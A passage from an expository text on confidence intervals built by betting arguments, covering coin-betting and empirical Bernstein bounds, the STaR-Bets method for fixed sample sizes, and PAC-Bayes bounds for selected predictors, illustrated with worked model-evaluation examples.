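Write H(m), as before, for the log-wealth of the best fixed bet against the candidate m after t losses. The earlier comparison with Hoeffding's bound rested on the inequality

H(m) ≥ t · kl(μ̂, m),

with equality when every loss is 0 or 1. Orabona and Jun prove it with Jensen's inequality. A loss X between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of 1 and 0, with weights X and 1 − X, so the gambler's multiplier is a weighted average too:

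1 + β(X − m) = X · (1 + β(1 − m)) + (1 − X) · (1 − βm).

The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

ln(1 + β(X − m)) ≥ X ln(1 + β(1 − m)) + (1 − X) ln(1 − βm).

If X is 0 or 1, one of the weights is zero and the two sides agree. Adding up over t losses with average μ̂ gives

Σ ln(1 + β(X_i − m)) ≥ t [μ̂ ln(1 + β(1 − m)) + (1 − μ̂) ln(1 − βm)].

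The right-hand side is largest at β = (μ̂ − m)/(m(1 − m)), which is Kelly's fraction with μ̂ in place of μ. The two logarithms then become ln(μ̂/m) and ln((1 − μ̂)/(1 − m)), and the right-hand side equals t · kl(μ̂, m).

For losses strictly between 0 and 1, the inequality can be very loose. In Example B, the best fixed bet against m = 0.347 turns 1 unit into about 370, while the KL divergence guarantees only 1.6.

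### A Bernstein bound from the same wealth

The regret argument has already produced one bound that depends on the spread of the losses, but its width was too large by a factor of √2. That derivation used ln(1 + y) ≥ y − y², while the logarithm near zero behaves like y − y²/2. One can't simply use y − y²/2, because it lies above the logarithm when y is negative. Orabona and Jun instead use the inequality of Fan, Grama and Liu in a symmetric form. For x and β between −1 and 1,

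ln(1 + βx) ≥ βx − g(β)x², where g(β) = −ln(1 − |β|) − |β| = β²/2 + |β|³/3 + …

For small bets the coefficient g(β) is close to β²/2, so the correct constant survives.

Let D = μ̂ − m, and let V be the average squared deviation of the losses from their running mean. The average of (X_i − m)² is then V + D², and summing the inequality gives

H(m) ≥ t [βD − g(β)(V + D²)].

The best choice is β = D/(|D| + V + D²), which is always an allowed bet. After one more elementary inequality for the logarithm, the result is

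H(m) ≥ tD² / (2(V + D²) + 4|D|/3).

Now write L for ln(1/δ) + R(t), the log-wealth at which the evaluator discards a candidate. Every surviving candidate has H(m) < L. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality for |D| shows that, once t exceeds 2L, all survivors satisfy

|D| < (2L/3 + √(4L²/9 + 2LV(t − 2L))) / (t − 2L).

For large t, this is at most about √(2VL/t) + 4L/(3t). The first term is the same as the first term of Bernstein's bound, but with the measured variance instead of the true variance and L instead of ln(2/δ).

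Like the cruder version, the formula uses none of δ to estimate the variance, whereas Maurer and Pontil used half of theirs. With δ = 0.05, however, it gives no interval before the tenth loss, while the inequality H(m) < L excludes some values of m from the first loss on.

### One inequality and one error level

Both derivations bound H(m) from below, so for any data set, every candidate with H(m) < L lies inside both the KL interval and the empirical Bernstein interval.

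The fast PRECiSE program already used this to combine two bounds without splitting δ. Jang and colleagues present it as a main advantage of the betting approach, since one can derive any number of relaxed forms and intersect them all at the full δ. They compare the inequality H(m) < L with the KL bound for coins. The KL bound is the tight, implicit version of Bernstein's inequality for right-or-wrong losses, and H(m) < L plays the same role for the empirical Bernstein inequality, with losses anywhere between 0 and 1.

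Orabona and Jun mention that the Jensen step can be refined further by drawing its straight line between the smallest and largest losses observed so far instead of between 0 and 1. In Example B every loss sits at one end of that shorter line, so the step introduces no slack. Hoeffding's proof could not use this refinement because it needs a range that also covers unseen losses. The betting argument still allows for a future loss of 1 through the limit on β.

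### The two examples again

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00. The regret bound ½ ln(πt) is 4.03 in Example A and 2.87 in Example B, so L is 7.02 and 5.87. The intervals are:

| Method | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| *At one sample size* | | |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.7% to 6.5% | does not apply |
| Bernoulli-KL | 3.3% to 7.1% | 0.187 to 0.432 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 1.9% to 8.1% | 0.167 to 0.433 |
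| *At every sample size* | | |
| Bernoulli-KL, δ split over sample sizes | 1.9% to 10.1% | 0.112 to 0.552 |
| Bernoulli-KL, from the regret bound | 2.8% to 8.0% | 0.162 to 0.468 |
| Empirical Bernstein, from the regret bound | 1.9% to 8.1% | 0.198 to 0.402 |
| Best fixed bet, no relaxation | 2.8% to 8.0% | 0.267 to 0.347 |

(The row with δ split uses the shares δ/(t(t + 1)). Splitting δ the same way with Clopper-Pearson limits would bring 10.1% down only to 9.7%.)

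In Example A all losses are 0 or 1, so the best fixed bet earns exactly t · kl(μ̂, m), and the last row can't improve on the KL row. The fixed-sample KL interval and the new one come from the same equation with different constants. The constant is ln(2/δ) = 3.69 for one sample size and 7.02 for all of them, compared with 17.5 for the union bound. If the error rate stayed at 5%, the company would have to grade about 2,000 questions with the new method to get the interval that the fixed-sample KL method gives at 1,000.

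The losses in Example B vary so little that a gambler can bet heavily. Against m = 0.347 the best bet is the largest downward bet allowed, β = −1.53, which in portfolio terms puts all the money in the success stock. A loss of 0.2 multiplies the wealth by 1.225 and a loss of 0.4 multiplies it by 0.919, so each pair of losses, one of each size, increases the wealth by 12.6%. There are fifty such pairs. In Example A the same strategy would go bankrupt at the model's first error. The KL bound ignores the spread of the losses, so it doesn't distinguish the two examples. In Example B, the rule against borrowing keeps the upper limit from falling further, since without it the best bet would be about four times as large.

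The upper limit of 0.347 is lower than every fixed-sample limit that an evaluator could compute from these 100 losses with the bounds of 1963 to 2009. Only Bernstein's inequality with the true variance supplied gives a lower one, at 0.339. Even the closed-form Bernstein bound from the regret argument, at 0.402, is well below Maurer and Pontil's 0.433. But these comparisons set tight modern methods against older ones whose convenient formulas waste a lot of data, so they are not evidence that a guarantee at every sample size leaves the limit no higher. To measure how much the stronger guarantee raises the limit, one has to compare it with the best available method for one sample size.

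### Compared with Clopper-Pearson

Clopper-Pearson is the standard choice for right-or-wrong losses at a single sample size. Orabona and Jun plotted its intervals alongside those from their PRECiSE-CO96 program for coins with means 0.1 and 0.5, at error levels of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They report that the program's intervals closely follow the Clopper-Pearson intervals from the first flip, and conclude that a practitioner does not lose too much by switching to PRECiSE-CO96.

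That is a fair description of small samples. For a model that gets everything right, both upper limits have simple formulas:

| Correct answers, no errors | Clopper-Pearson | PRECiSE-CO96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0070 |

After one answer, the two limits agree exactly. After a thousand, the guarantee at every sample size nearly doubles the limit, and the ratio keeps growing slowly because the regret grows like ½ ln t. In Example A, PRECiSE-CO96's sharper regret gives an interval of 2.9% to 7.9%, which is 1.8 times as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval. An evaluator who wants an upper limit of 6.5% at a steady 5% error rate needs nearly four times as many questions. The guarantee may be worthwhile if each question costs a few cents and the evaluator hopes to stop early, but it is a poor choice if the benchmark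 has only 1,000 questions and someone will grade all of them anyway.

### Why low regret is the wrong aim when n is known

The extra width of the betting intervals comes from R(t), which pays for not knowing how much to bet, and not from Ville's inequality.

In Example B, if the evaluator had committed half of the money in advance to the all-in downward bet, a candidate could have been discarded as soon as that half had grown 40-fold, instead of when the best fixed bet had grown about 355-fold. The upper limit would have been 0.332 instead of 0.347, and still valid at every sample size. But this bet suits only samples of about this size. With more losses of the same kind, the limit would not fall below 0.307, because all-in bets lose money against candidates closer to 0.3 than that.

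An evaluator who will stop at a known n can work out the right size almost completely. Most candidates don't matter for the width of the interval: the distant ones will go whatever the bet, and the close ones will stay. Only the borderline ones count, where the best bet just reaches the threshold. Let S be the sum of X_i − m over the n losses and Q the sum of their squares. Much as in the derivation of the variance-tuned bets, the best fraction against a borderline candidate is about

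β = √(2 ln(1/δ)/Q).

This formula is useful because it requires Q but not S. Voráček and Orabona point out that Q/n settles near a constant, while S/n for a borderline candidate is of order 1/√n and therefore hard to estimate with small relative error. Relative error matters because a gambler who bets twice the best fraction ends with a log-wealth of about zero.

A low-regret strategy solves a harder problem than the evaluator needs to, because it has to stay close to the best fixed bet on every sequence, including those on which that bet makes millions. The evaluator rejects the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, so further winnings don't help. Voráček and Orabona note that even the portfolio strategy with the smallest possible regret for a known number of rounds, which Ordentlich and Cover found in 1998, leaves an extra logarithm of n in the width. This is a concession from Orabona,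 who had argued alongside Jun that betting without a regret guarantee was a step back. That argument concerned confidence sequences, so the two positions are compatible, but at a fixed sample size Orabona now starts from the reasoning of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

### Betting against a deadline

In 2025, Voráček and Orabona proposed a method called STaR-Bets, where STaR stands for "Sequential Target-Recalculating". They introduce it with a game in which a gambler may bet on n tosses of a fair coin and wins by multiplying the starting money by k. Any money beyond that is worthless.

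With n = 2 tosses and a target of k = 4/3 times the starting money, the gambler first bets a third of the money on heads. If heads comes up, the gambler has reached the target and stops. If tails comes up, two thirds of the money remains, and the gambler bets it all on heads, so winning the second toss brings the total to 4/3. The gambler reaches the target in three of the four possible outcomes. No strategy can do better, since Markov's inequality limits the chance of reaching the target to 1/k = 3/4.

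Once play begins, the original n and k no longer matter, only the number of tosses left and the factor by which the money must still grow. The gambler should stop on reaching the target and otherwise finish with nothing, because any leftover money could have been bet to improve the chance of reaching it. Cover had already shown in his 1974 report that an optimal strategy must end in one of these two ways. This is because expected wealth in a fair game is 1, so if the final wealth is always 0 or 1/δ, it equals 1/δ with probability exactly δ, and the test uses its whole error level.

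A gambler who always bets the same fraction of their wealth breaks both rules. Their wealth may pass the target and then fall back before the deadline, or it may end at an intermediate value that is of no use.

The repair is easiest to see in a betting version of Hoeffding's bound. To test whether the mean exceeds m, start with W = 1 and multiply W after each observation by exp(β(X − m) − β²/8). Hoeffding's lemma makes this a game that is fair or worse when m is the true mean. The classical bound uses β = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n) throughout. The recalculating version uses

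β = √(8 ln(1/(δW)) / rounds left)

and stops once W reaches 1/δ. Voráček and Orabona prove that it rejects m whenever the classical version does, and sometimes when the classical version doesn't. The classical β minimises the total that the observations must reach for a rejection. Recalculating solves the same minimisation again for the remaining rounds, so the required total can only go down. The same proof works for Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. In both cases the interval gets narrower, or at worst stays the same, at no cost in assumptions.

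STaR-Bets applies the idea to ordinary wealth, 1 + β(X − m) per round. For a one-sided test it bets

β = √(2 (ln(1/δ) − ln W) / (rounds left · v)),

where v estimates the average of (X − m)² from past data, plus a safety margin, and β may not exceed 1. (For an upper limit on the risk, the gambler applies the same rule to 1 − X. A two-sided interval takes δ/2 for each side.) A simpler variant, called Bets, keeps ln(1/δ) and n in place of the two quantities that change.

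In Example A, with a wealth target of 40 for each side and v close to the true variance, the opening fraction is about 0.39. Halfway through the questions, STaR-Bets raises the fraction to 0.56 if the wealth is still 1, or lowers it to 0.24 if the wealth has reached 20. If the wealth is still 1 with ten questions left, it bets the maximum.

### What the proof covers

Both variants give valid intervals, but the theorem about width applies to Bets alone. For independent losses with variance σ² > 0, any c > 0 and any failure probability α, once n is large enough Bets rejects with probability at least 1 − α every candidate

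m ≤ μ̂ − σ√((2 + c) ln(1/δ)/n).

The required sample size grows no faster than 1/c⁴. In the limit, this is the leading term of Bernstein's inequality with known variance, without the extra ln n from regret.

In the introduction to the first version of the paper, Voráček and Orabona wrote that STaR-Bets provably achieves the optimal bound. In the final version, they credit the result to Bets and state that they could not prove it for STaR-Bets. The proof also uses a much larger safety margin than the program they ran. The margin in the proof is 10 ln(8/α) · n/(t − 1)². With α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this would still be larger than the whole variance of Example A at the last question, so the gambler would bet too cautiously throughout. The program instead uses a margin of m · n/(t − 1)², which they chose by experiment.

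### How it did in experiments

Voráček and Orabona ran each method 1,000 times on coins with means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and on a range of Beta distributions, with sample sizes from 10 to 1,000. They plotted the distribution of each method's lower confidence limits. Unlike an average width, these plots also show how often a limit lands above the true mean.

On coin flips, STaR-Bets performed almost as well as a randomised version of Clopper-Pearson that is optimal for this case, and better than the ordinary version in small samples. In larger samples all three methods were nearly equal, and clearly better than the fixed-sample version of the hedged bets of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The hedged intervals almost always contained the mean, which suggests they were wider than necessary, while the miss rate of STaR-Bets was statistically indistinguishable from δ in most settings. On the Beta distributions,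 the main rival was the textbook t-interval. When the distribution was skewed towards 1, the t-interval was often shorter than the STaR-Bets interval but missed the mean more often than it should.

STaR-Bets beat Clopper-Pearson with the help of a random draw, which an ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't use. At the end of the test, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects m if the wealth is at least U/δ. The chance of a false rejection is still at most δ, but two evaluators with identical data can report different intervals. Without the random draw, plain Bets did about as well as the hedged bets, and STaR-Bets still did much better than both, so most of the gain over earlier betting methods seems to come from the recalculation. The interval also depends on the order of the losses, as with other strategies that adjust their bets.

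Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, treat the choice of bets as a control problem whose goal is to reach 1/δ before the deadline. Kelly's rule can do badly when time is short. In one of their examples, a coin has mean 0.6, the gambler bets against m = 0.5, and the money must grow 20-fold in 20 tosses. Kelly's fraction succeeds with probability 0.0009, while a fraction nearly four times as large succeeds with probability 0.13. They trained a neural network on simulated data to choose among half the estimated Kelly bet, the full Kelly bet and the maximum bet. In tests with deadlines of 100 and 200, the network gave narrower intervals than STaR-Bets.

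A more basic shortfall appears in large samples, where the theorem for Bets gives a wider interval than the normal approximation. For a two-sided 95% interval, the theorem gives √(2 ln 40) = 2.72 standard errors on each side, and the normal approximation gives 1.96. Voráček and Orabona nonetheless describe the width of Bets as that of a normal approximation, which nobody can improve. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, trace the corresponding loss in STaR-Bets to its stopping rule. STaR-Bets rejects even on runs that reach the target early but would have drifted back to an unremarkable total by the deadline. It uses part of its error level on those runs, while the most powerful test for normal data uses only the final total.

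Their own strategy bets so that the gambler's wealth, as a share of the target, tracks the probability that the final total will fall in that test's rejection region. At the start it bets in proportion to 2.34, where STaR-Bets uses 2.72. For independent losses, the resulting interval shrinks to the 1.96 standard errors of the normal approximation and keeps an exact guarantee at every n. In their simulations, the interval was narrower than the one from STaR-Bets for every distribution they tried, once n was large enough.

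So an evaluator who fixes n can now have a betting interval almost as narrow as the textbook one in large samples, and Example A's 2.8% to 8.0% should be compared with roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. Fixing n becomes a disadvantage when plans change. Voráček and Orabona point out that by Ville's inequality their intervals are also valid at every sample size before n, but up to a constant the width after t losses is √(n ln(1/δ))/t. A quarter of the way through, that is about twice the width that bets sized for that sample size would give, and they recommend methods like PRECiSE for anyone who needs a confidence sequence. Going past n is worse, because by then STaR-Bets has bankrupted most of the gamblers whose candidates remain in the interval. If the upper limit comes out at 0.101 and the company wants to grade another hundred emails, those gamblers have no money left to bet, so no amount of new data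 can exclude their candidates.

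## When the predictor was chosen with the same data, 2023 to 2024

Every interval so far has been for a model chosen without using the test data. Suppose instead that a company tests ten models on the same 1,000 questions and releases the one with the fewest errors. That model gets 50 wrong, as in Example A, but the interval of 2.8% to 8.0% no longer has its 95% guarantee, because choosing the model with the fewest errors favors models that were lucky on these questions.

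If all ten models had a risk of 6% and erred independently, each would get about 60 questions wrong on average, but the best of the ten would typically get about 48 wrong. If each model's interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below its risk, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The released model has the lowest interval, so 22% is also the chance that its interval lies entirely below its risk.

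Training is the same problem on a much larger scale, since it picks one setting of the weights out of an enormous number.

The classical remedy is a bound that holds for every available predictor at once, with a penalty that depends on how rich the whole collection is. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares this to an all-you-can-eat buffet, where customers pay at the entrance and then take what they like. For large neural networks the entrance fee is usually so high that the bound exceeds 1. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, charge for what the customer takes. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

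### Prior, posterior and penalty

Before seeing any data, the evaluator spreads a total weight of 1 over the predictors. This distribution is the prior, P₀. After seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a second distribution, the posterior P, by any method. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the evaluator doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule or believe in the prior. The bound applies to the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from P.

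The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(θ) ln(P(θ)/P₀(θ)),

where θ stands for a predictor. (For a continuous range of predictors, the sum becomes an integral.) The penalty is zero if the posterior equals the prior, and it grows as P moves weight onto predictors to which P₀ gave little.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that if P puts all its weight on a single predictor θ, the penalty is ln(1/P₀(θ)). For one of ten models with equal prior weights, that is ln 10, or 2.30. Dividing the posterior equally between the best two models reduces the penalty to ln 5, or 1.61. Keeping equal weights on all ten reduces it to zero, but then the company learns only about their average risk.

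### The theorem and its proof

Write μ(θ) for the risk of predictor θ, and H_t(θ) for the log-wealth that the best fixed bet against μ(θ) would have earned on the first t losses of θ. Jang and colleagues proved that, for independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ P(θ) H_t(θ) < ln(1/δ) + R(t) + KL(P‖P₀) for every t and every P.

Here R(t) is the regret bound of the universal portfolio, roughly ½ ln(πt). With a single predictor, the penalty is zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier confidence sequence. "Every P" includes posteriors that change with each new example, so the company can retrain and stop whenever it likes, as long as the prior stays the same.

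The proof starts with one imaginary gambler per predictor. Gambler θ bets against the true risk μ(θ) with the universal portfolio and has wealth W_t(θ) after t observed losses. Each game is fair, so each gambler's wealth is a martingale that starts at 1.

Next, average the wealth over the prior:

M_t = Σ P₀(θ) W_t(θ).

This is the ten-pot argument again, with the money spread over predictors instead of betting fractions. The weights P₀(θ) do not depend on the data, so M_t is also a martingale that starts at 1. An average of fair games is fair even if the gamblers' fortunes rise and fall together because they all see the same examples.

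The step that deals with the choice of P is a change of measure, usually credited to Donsker and Varadhan (1975). For any function g of the predictor,

Σ P(θ) g(θ) − KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(θ) ln(e^{g(θ)} P₀(θ)/P(θ)) ≤ ln Σ P₀(θ) e^{g(θ)}.

The equality only rearranges terms, and the inequality holds because the logarithm is concave. Setting g(θ) = ln W_t(θ) gives

Σ P(θ) ln W_t(θ) ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + ln M_t.

This is true for every P and involves no probability, so it doesn't matter how the company arrived at its posterior. The right-hand side depends on P only through the penalty.

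By Ville's inequality, M_t stays below 1/δ at all sample sizes with probability at least 1 − δ. A single application covers all predictors, posteriors and sample sizes. The regret bound gives H_t(θ) ≤ ln W_t(θ) + R(t) for each predictor, and averaging this over P completes the proof.

### Choosing from ten models, or a million

For the best of ten models, the threshold in Example A rises from 7.02 to 7.02 + 2.30 = 9.32. The company keeps every m with 1,000 · kl(0.05, m) below 9.32, and the upper limit rises from 8.0% to 8.5%. The table also gives upper limits for longer lists of models, with equal prior weights, and for Example B, which has 100 partial-credit losses of 0.2 and 0.4.

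| Models on the list | Penalty | Example A | Example B, best fixed bet | Example B, Bernoulli-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0% | 0.347 | 0.468 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 8.5% | 0.362 | 0.499 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 10.7% | 0.431 | 0.610 |

The penalty grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so it stays manageable even with a million candidates. But the company has to fix the list before it sees the results. If an engineer studies the 50 errors and builds an eleventh model to avoid them, the theorem doesn't cover that model, because it had no prior weight.

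The weights need not be equal. If the company gives half the prior weight to its favourite and an eighteenth to each of the other nine, the upper limit with 50 errors is 8.2% for the favourite and 8.7% for any other model.

For a single model chosen from a finite list, PAC-Bayes gives the same threshold as the union bound. With ten models, running each confidence sequence at error level δ/10 raises the threshold to ln(10/δ) + R(t). PAC-Bayes is more useful than the union bound when the posterior is spread over many predictors, or when the predictors form a continuum, so there is no finite number to divide δ by.

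### Three older bounds, now at every sample size

Jang and colleagues recover several earlier PAC-Bayes bounds by replacing H_t(θ) with a smaller, simpler expression. Here L is the whole threshold, ln(1/δ) + R(t) + KL(P‖P₀), and μ̂_P and μ_P are the observed loss and the risk, both averaged over P.

A Bernoulli-KL version comes from the fact that the best fixed bet earns at least t times the divergence kl. The average of kl(μ̂(θ), μ(θ)) over P is therefore below L/t. The divergence is convex in its two arguments taken together, so averaging the arguments first can only make it smaller:

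kl(μ̂_P, μ_P) < L/t.

Andreas Maurer proved a bound of this form for a single sample size in 2004. In the version used in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), his bound has ln(2√t) where the new one has R(t). At 1,000 examples, ln(2√t) is 4.15 and R(t) is 4.03, so the bound for all sample sizes is slightly tighter than the usual bound for one. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) uses a sharper constant from Maurer's analysis, which lowers the fixed-sample term to 3.84. With either constant, extending the guarantee to every sample size loosens the bound little or not at all here, because the fixed-sample PAC-Bayes bound already contained a term of about ½ ln t.

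That term isn't always needed at a fixed sample size. *Introduction to Machine Learning* notes that its own similar logarithmic term is unnecessary when the posterior is a single predictor. If the company commits to 1,000 questions and picks one of ten models, the ordinary Bernoulli-KL interval at error level δ/10 gives an upper limit of 7.7%, compared with 8.5%.

David McAllester's bound of 1998 is the PAC-Bayes counterpart of Hoeffding's. Jang and colleagues use ln(1 + y) ≥ y − y² to get

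|μ̂_P − μ_P| ≤ 2√(L/t),

which they present as a sanity check. The KL version and the inequality kl(x, m) ≥ 2(m − x)² give √(L/(2t)), which is narrower by a factor of nearly three.

The empirical Bernstein bound uses V, the average squared deviation of each predictor's losses from their own running mean, averaged over P. Once t exceeds 2L,

|μ̂_P − μ_P| ≤ √(2LVt)/(t − 2L) + 2L/(t − 2L).

Tolstikhin and Seldin proved a bound of this kind for a single sample size in 2013. The convenient formula is loose in small samples. For the best of ten models in Example B, it gives an upper limit of 0.544, worse than the KL bound's 0.499. Solving the quadratic inequality behind it gives 0.444, and using the best fixed bet directly gives 0.362.

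*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) adapts the KL bound to losses with several possible values. It splits each loss into binary parts, bounds each part with the KL inequality and adds the bounds.

### Computing the interval

The sharpest interval comes from the theorem itself. The evaluator doesn't know the risks μ(θ), so the program considers every way of assigning a candidate risk h(θ) to each predictor. For the upper limit, it finds the largest value of

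Σ P(θ) h(θ)

among the assignments for which the average log-wealth against h(θ) is at most L. For the lower limit it finds the smallest value.

Suppose the company's posterior gives equal weight to two of the ten models, one with 20 errors in 1,000 and one with 80. The threshold of 7.02 + 1.61 = 8.63 applies to the two models jointly. In the program's worst case, their risks are about 3.5% and 13.1%, which average 8.3%. The relaxed KL bound, which uses only the average error rate of 5%, gives 8.4%. The program's gain over this bound is larger for steady partial-credit losses.

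With thousands of predictors, the program has thousands of unknowns, but Jang and colleagues prove that the best fixed bet's log-wealth is a convex function of the candidate risk. This makes the problem convex, so a standard solver can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

For a neural network with random weights, P covers infinitely many predictors, so the program has to use a sample of them. It draws K groups of m predictors from P and solves the problem within each group. It then takes the largest of the K upper limits and adds a small KL margin, since m predictors only approximate the average over P.

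The difficulty is that log-wealth can be arbitrarily large, so the usual inequalities don't limit how far a group's average strays from the average over P. The authors fall back on Markov's inequality. A group's average exceeds C times the true average with probability at most 1/C, and all K groups do so with probability at most C^{−K}. With C = e and K = ln(1/δ), rounded up, that is at most δ. The program therefore allows each group a log-wealth of C · L instead of L. Together with the theorem and the final margin, the total error probability is 3δ. (The printed margin uses ln(K/(2δ)), while a union bound over K groups and both ends gives ln(2K/δ). The difference is negligible if m is in the thousands.)

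Multiplying the threshold by e makes the interval about 1.65 times as wide in large samples. According to the paper, any factor C above 1 works in place of e, so more computation can remove most of the extra width. At δ = 0.05, four groups need C = 2.11, and a hundred groups need only 1.03. The paper suggests m = n² as a reasonable group size if the log-wealth doesn't vary too much. For 1,000 questions, that means a million networks per group, each of which must answer every question.

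### The experiments

Jang and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic data, doubling the sample size from 2 up to 32,768 (2¹⁵) and averaging 20 repetitions at each size. In one experiment the data are fair coin flips and there are two predictors, one whose loss is always zero and one whose loss equals the result of the flip. The prior gives the second predictor a weight of 0.8, and the posterior gives it 0.9. The other main experiment uses normally distributed data and seven predictors, with losses spread between 0 and 1.

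They compared the convex program with bounds by McAllester, Maurer, Tolstikhin and Seldin, and London and Sandler (2019). They also ran a KL version of the program, which replaces the best fixed bet's log-wealth with t · kl. The full program's intervals were consistently the narrowest, even though they hold at all sample sizes simultaneously and the competing bounds hold at only one. On the coin flips, the KL version gave the same interval as the full program, because the losses are all 0 or 1, and that interval was still narrower than Maurer's. On the normal data, the KL version's interval was very close to Maurer's, so nearly all of the full program's improvement over Maurer's bound there came from the sharper log-wealth.

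These experiments check the arithmetic more than they test learning. Neither main experiment involves a trained network, and the posteriors were fixed in advance instead of fitted to the data. The KL penalties are only 0.04 and 0.15, smaller than the penalty for choosing between two models would be.

An appendix tests the Monte Carlo version on 32 examples, with one random parameter, four groups and up to 1,024 draws per group. It gave narrower intervals than Maurer's bound once the groups were large enough. The comparison isn't quite even, because with δ = 0.05 the Monte Carlo version has a guarantee of 1 − 3δ, or 85%, while the paper's procedure for Maurer's bound guarantees more than 90%. The published formula for that procedure also allows a Monte Carlo error of √(ln(2/δ)/M) in the KL divergence for M draws, although the Chernoff argument requires only ln(2/δ)/M. If the code follows the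 formula, Maurer's intervals were wider than necessary.

### Where the theorem is hard to use

Most companies deploy one network, but the theorem applies to a predictor drawn at random from P. If the prior is a smooth distribution over weights, a posterior concentrated on a single setting of the weights has an infinite penalty, so the evaluator has to add random noise to the weights and certify the noisy network.

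Even then the penalty can be very large. If the prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with variance 1, and the posterior only narrows the variance to 0.25, the penalty is 0.32 per weight, or about 3,200 for ten thousand weights. After 1,000 examples without an error, the upper limit on the risk would still be 96%.

Training the prior on part of the data and using only the rest in the bound can reduce the penalty. Jang and colleagues credit this technique with most of the informative bounds for deep networks, and it also works with their theorem. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* extends it to a sequence of priors, each updated from the last. The penalty can also be larger than necessary because many settings of the weights produce the same predictions. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) measures the divergence between distributions over behaviours instead of weights, and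 shows that this never increases the penalty. The coin-betting theorem allows the same substitution because the gamblers' wealth depends only on the losses.

The evaluator also has to find a good posterior. For simpler PAC-Bayes bounds, the best one has a known formula, the Gibbs distribution, which multiplies each predictor's prior weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the predictor's observed loss grows. No such formula is known for the coin-betting bound, which Jang and colleagues list as a limitation. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues agree that the bound is tighter than its predecessors but object that it is hard to interpret and does not directly help the evaluator choose a posterior.

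They also argue that any PAC-Bayes bound can cover all sample sizes by splitting δ among them, which loosens the bound only slightly. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, reject such union bounds as falling short "theoretically, practically, and aesthetically". Who is right depends on the size of the penalty. At 1,000 examples, the split adds 13.8 to the threshold, as much as choosing from a million models would. That is a large increase when choosing the best of ten models, but hardly noticeable next to 3,200.

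The independence assumption is less restrictive, because the martingale step needs only that each predictor's expected next loss, given the earlier examples, equals its risk. Chugg and colleagues derive bounds of this type without independence, using a recipe that includes the coin-betting theorem as a special case. If the model will be used on a different stream from the one that supplied the examples, the evaluator has to reweight the losses. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses this problem.

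Fresh held-out data avoid nearly all of these difficulties. If the company can get 1,000 new questions after choosing its model, it needs no penalty, prior or random noise, and the upper limit at 50 errors is again 8.0%. If it has only 1,000 questions, it can choose the model on 500 and score it on the other 500. At an error rate of 5%, the upper limit is then 9.4%, compared with 8.5% when all the questions are used for both purposes. The two approaches give the same limit when the company chooses from a list of about 560 models. When gradient descent chooses the model from a continuum of weights, a separate test set is almost always simpler and gives a tighter limit.

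### A smaller penalty than KL

The KL divergence appears in the proof because of the change of measure, as it does in nearly every PAC-Bayes bound. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can make a bound much looser than necessary. All four people who proved the coin-betting theorem worked on that paper.

The KL penalty is wasteful when the posterior P gives a predictor a small weight p and the prior P₀ gave it a far smaller one, p/a. The penalty is then about p ln a, which grows without limit as a increases. But only a share p of the weight has moved, and losses lie between 0 and 1, so the average risk can't have changed by more than p. The share of weight that moves is the total variation distance (TV), half the sum of |P(θ) − P₀(θ)|.

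The new penalty takes both into account. With r(θ) = P(θ)/P₀(θ), it is

D = Σ P₀(θ) |r(θ) − 1| √(ln(1 + c²(r(θ) − 1)²)), where c = √(2t)/δ.

D is called the ZCP divergence, after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, who found a similar expression in 2022 while studying the regret of online algorithms. Apart from logarithmic terms, D is at most of order √(KL · TV), while the older bounds have √KL. Since TV never exceeds 1, the new penalty is never worse in order of magnitude.

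The proof also starts from gamblers. Write S(θ) for the sum of a predictor's losses minus t times its risk. The best fixed bet against μ(θ) earns at least exp(S(θ)²/(4t)), so by the regret bound and Ville's inequality the average of this quantity over the prior is unlikely to be large. The authors then write the average of S over P as its average over P₀ plus a correction with weights r(θ) − 1. Where the posterior agrees with the prior, the correction is zero and costs nothing. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average observed loss and the average risk differ in a given direction by at most

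(√2 · D + 2 + √(ln(2√t/δ)))/√t for every t and every P.

The constants matter at ordinary sample sizes. For the best of ten models at 1,000 questions, this margin is about 48 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the Hoeffding-type bound with the KL penalty gives 6.8 points. In an example like the paper's own, with p = 0.001 and a = exp(1/p²), the new margin is 0.22 and the KL margin is 0.71. A cruder argument gives a smaller margin than either in that example, 0.06, by bounding the average over the prior, which has no penalty, and adding 2p for the weight that moved.

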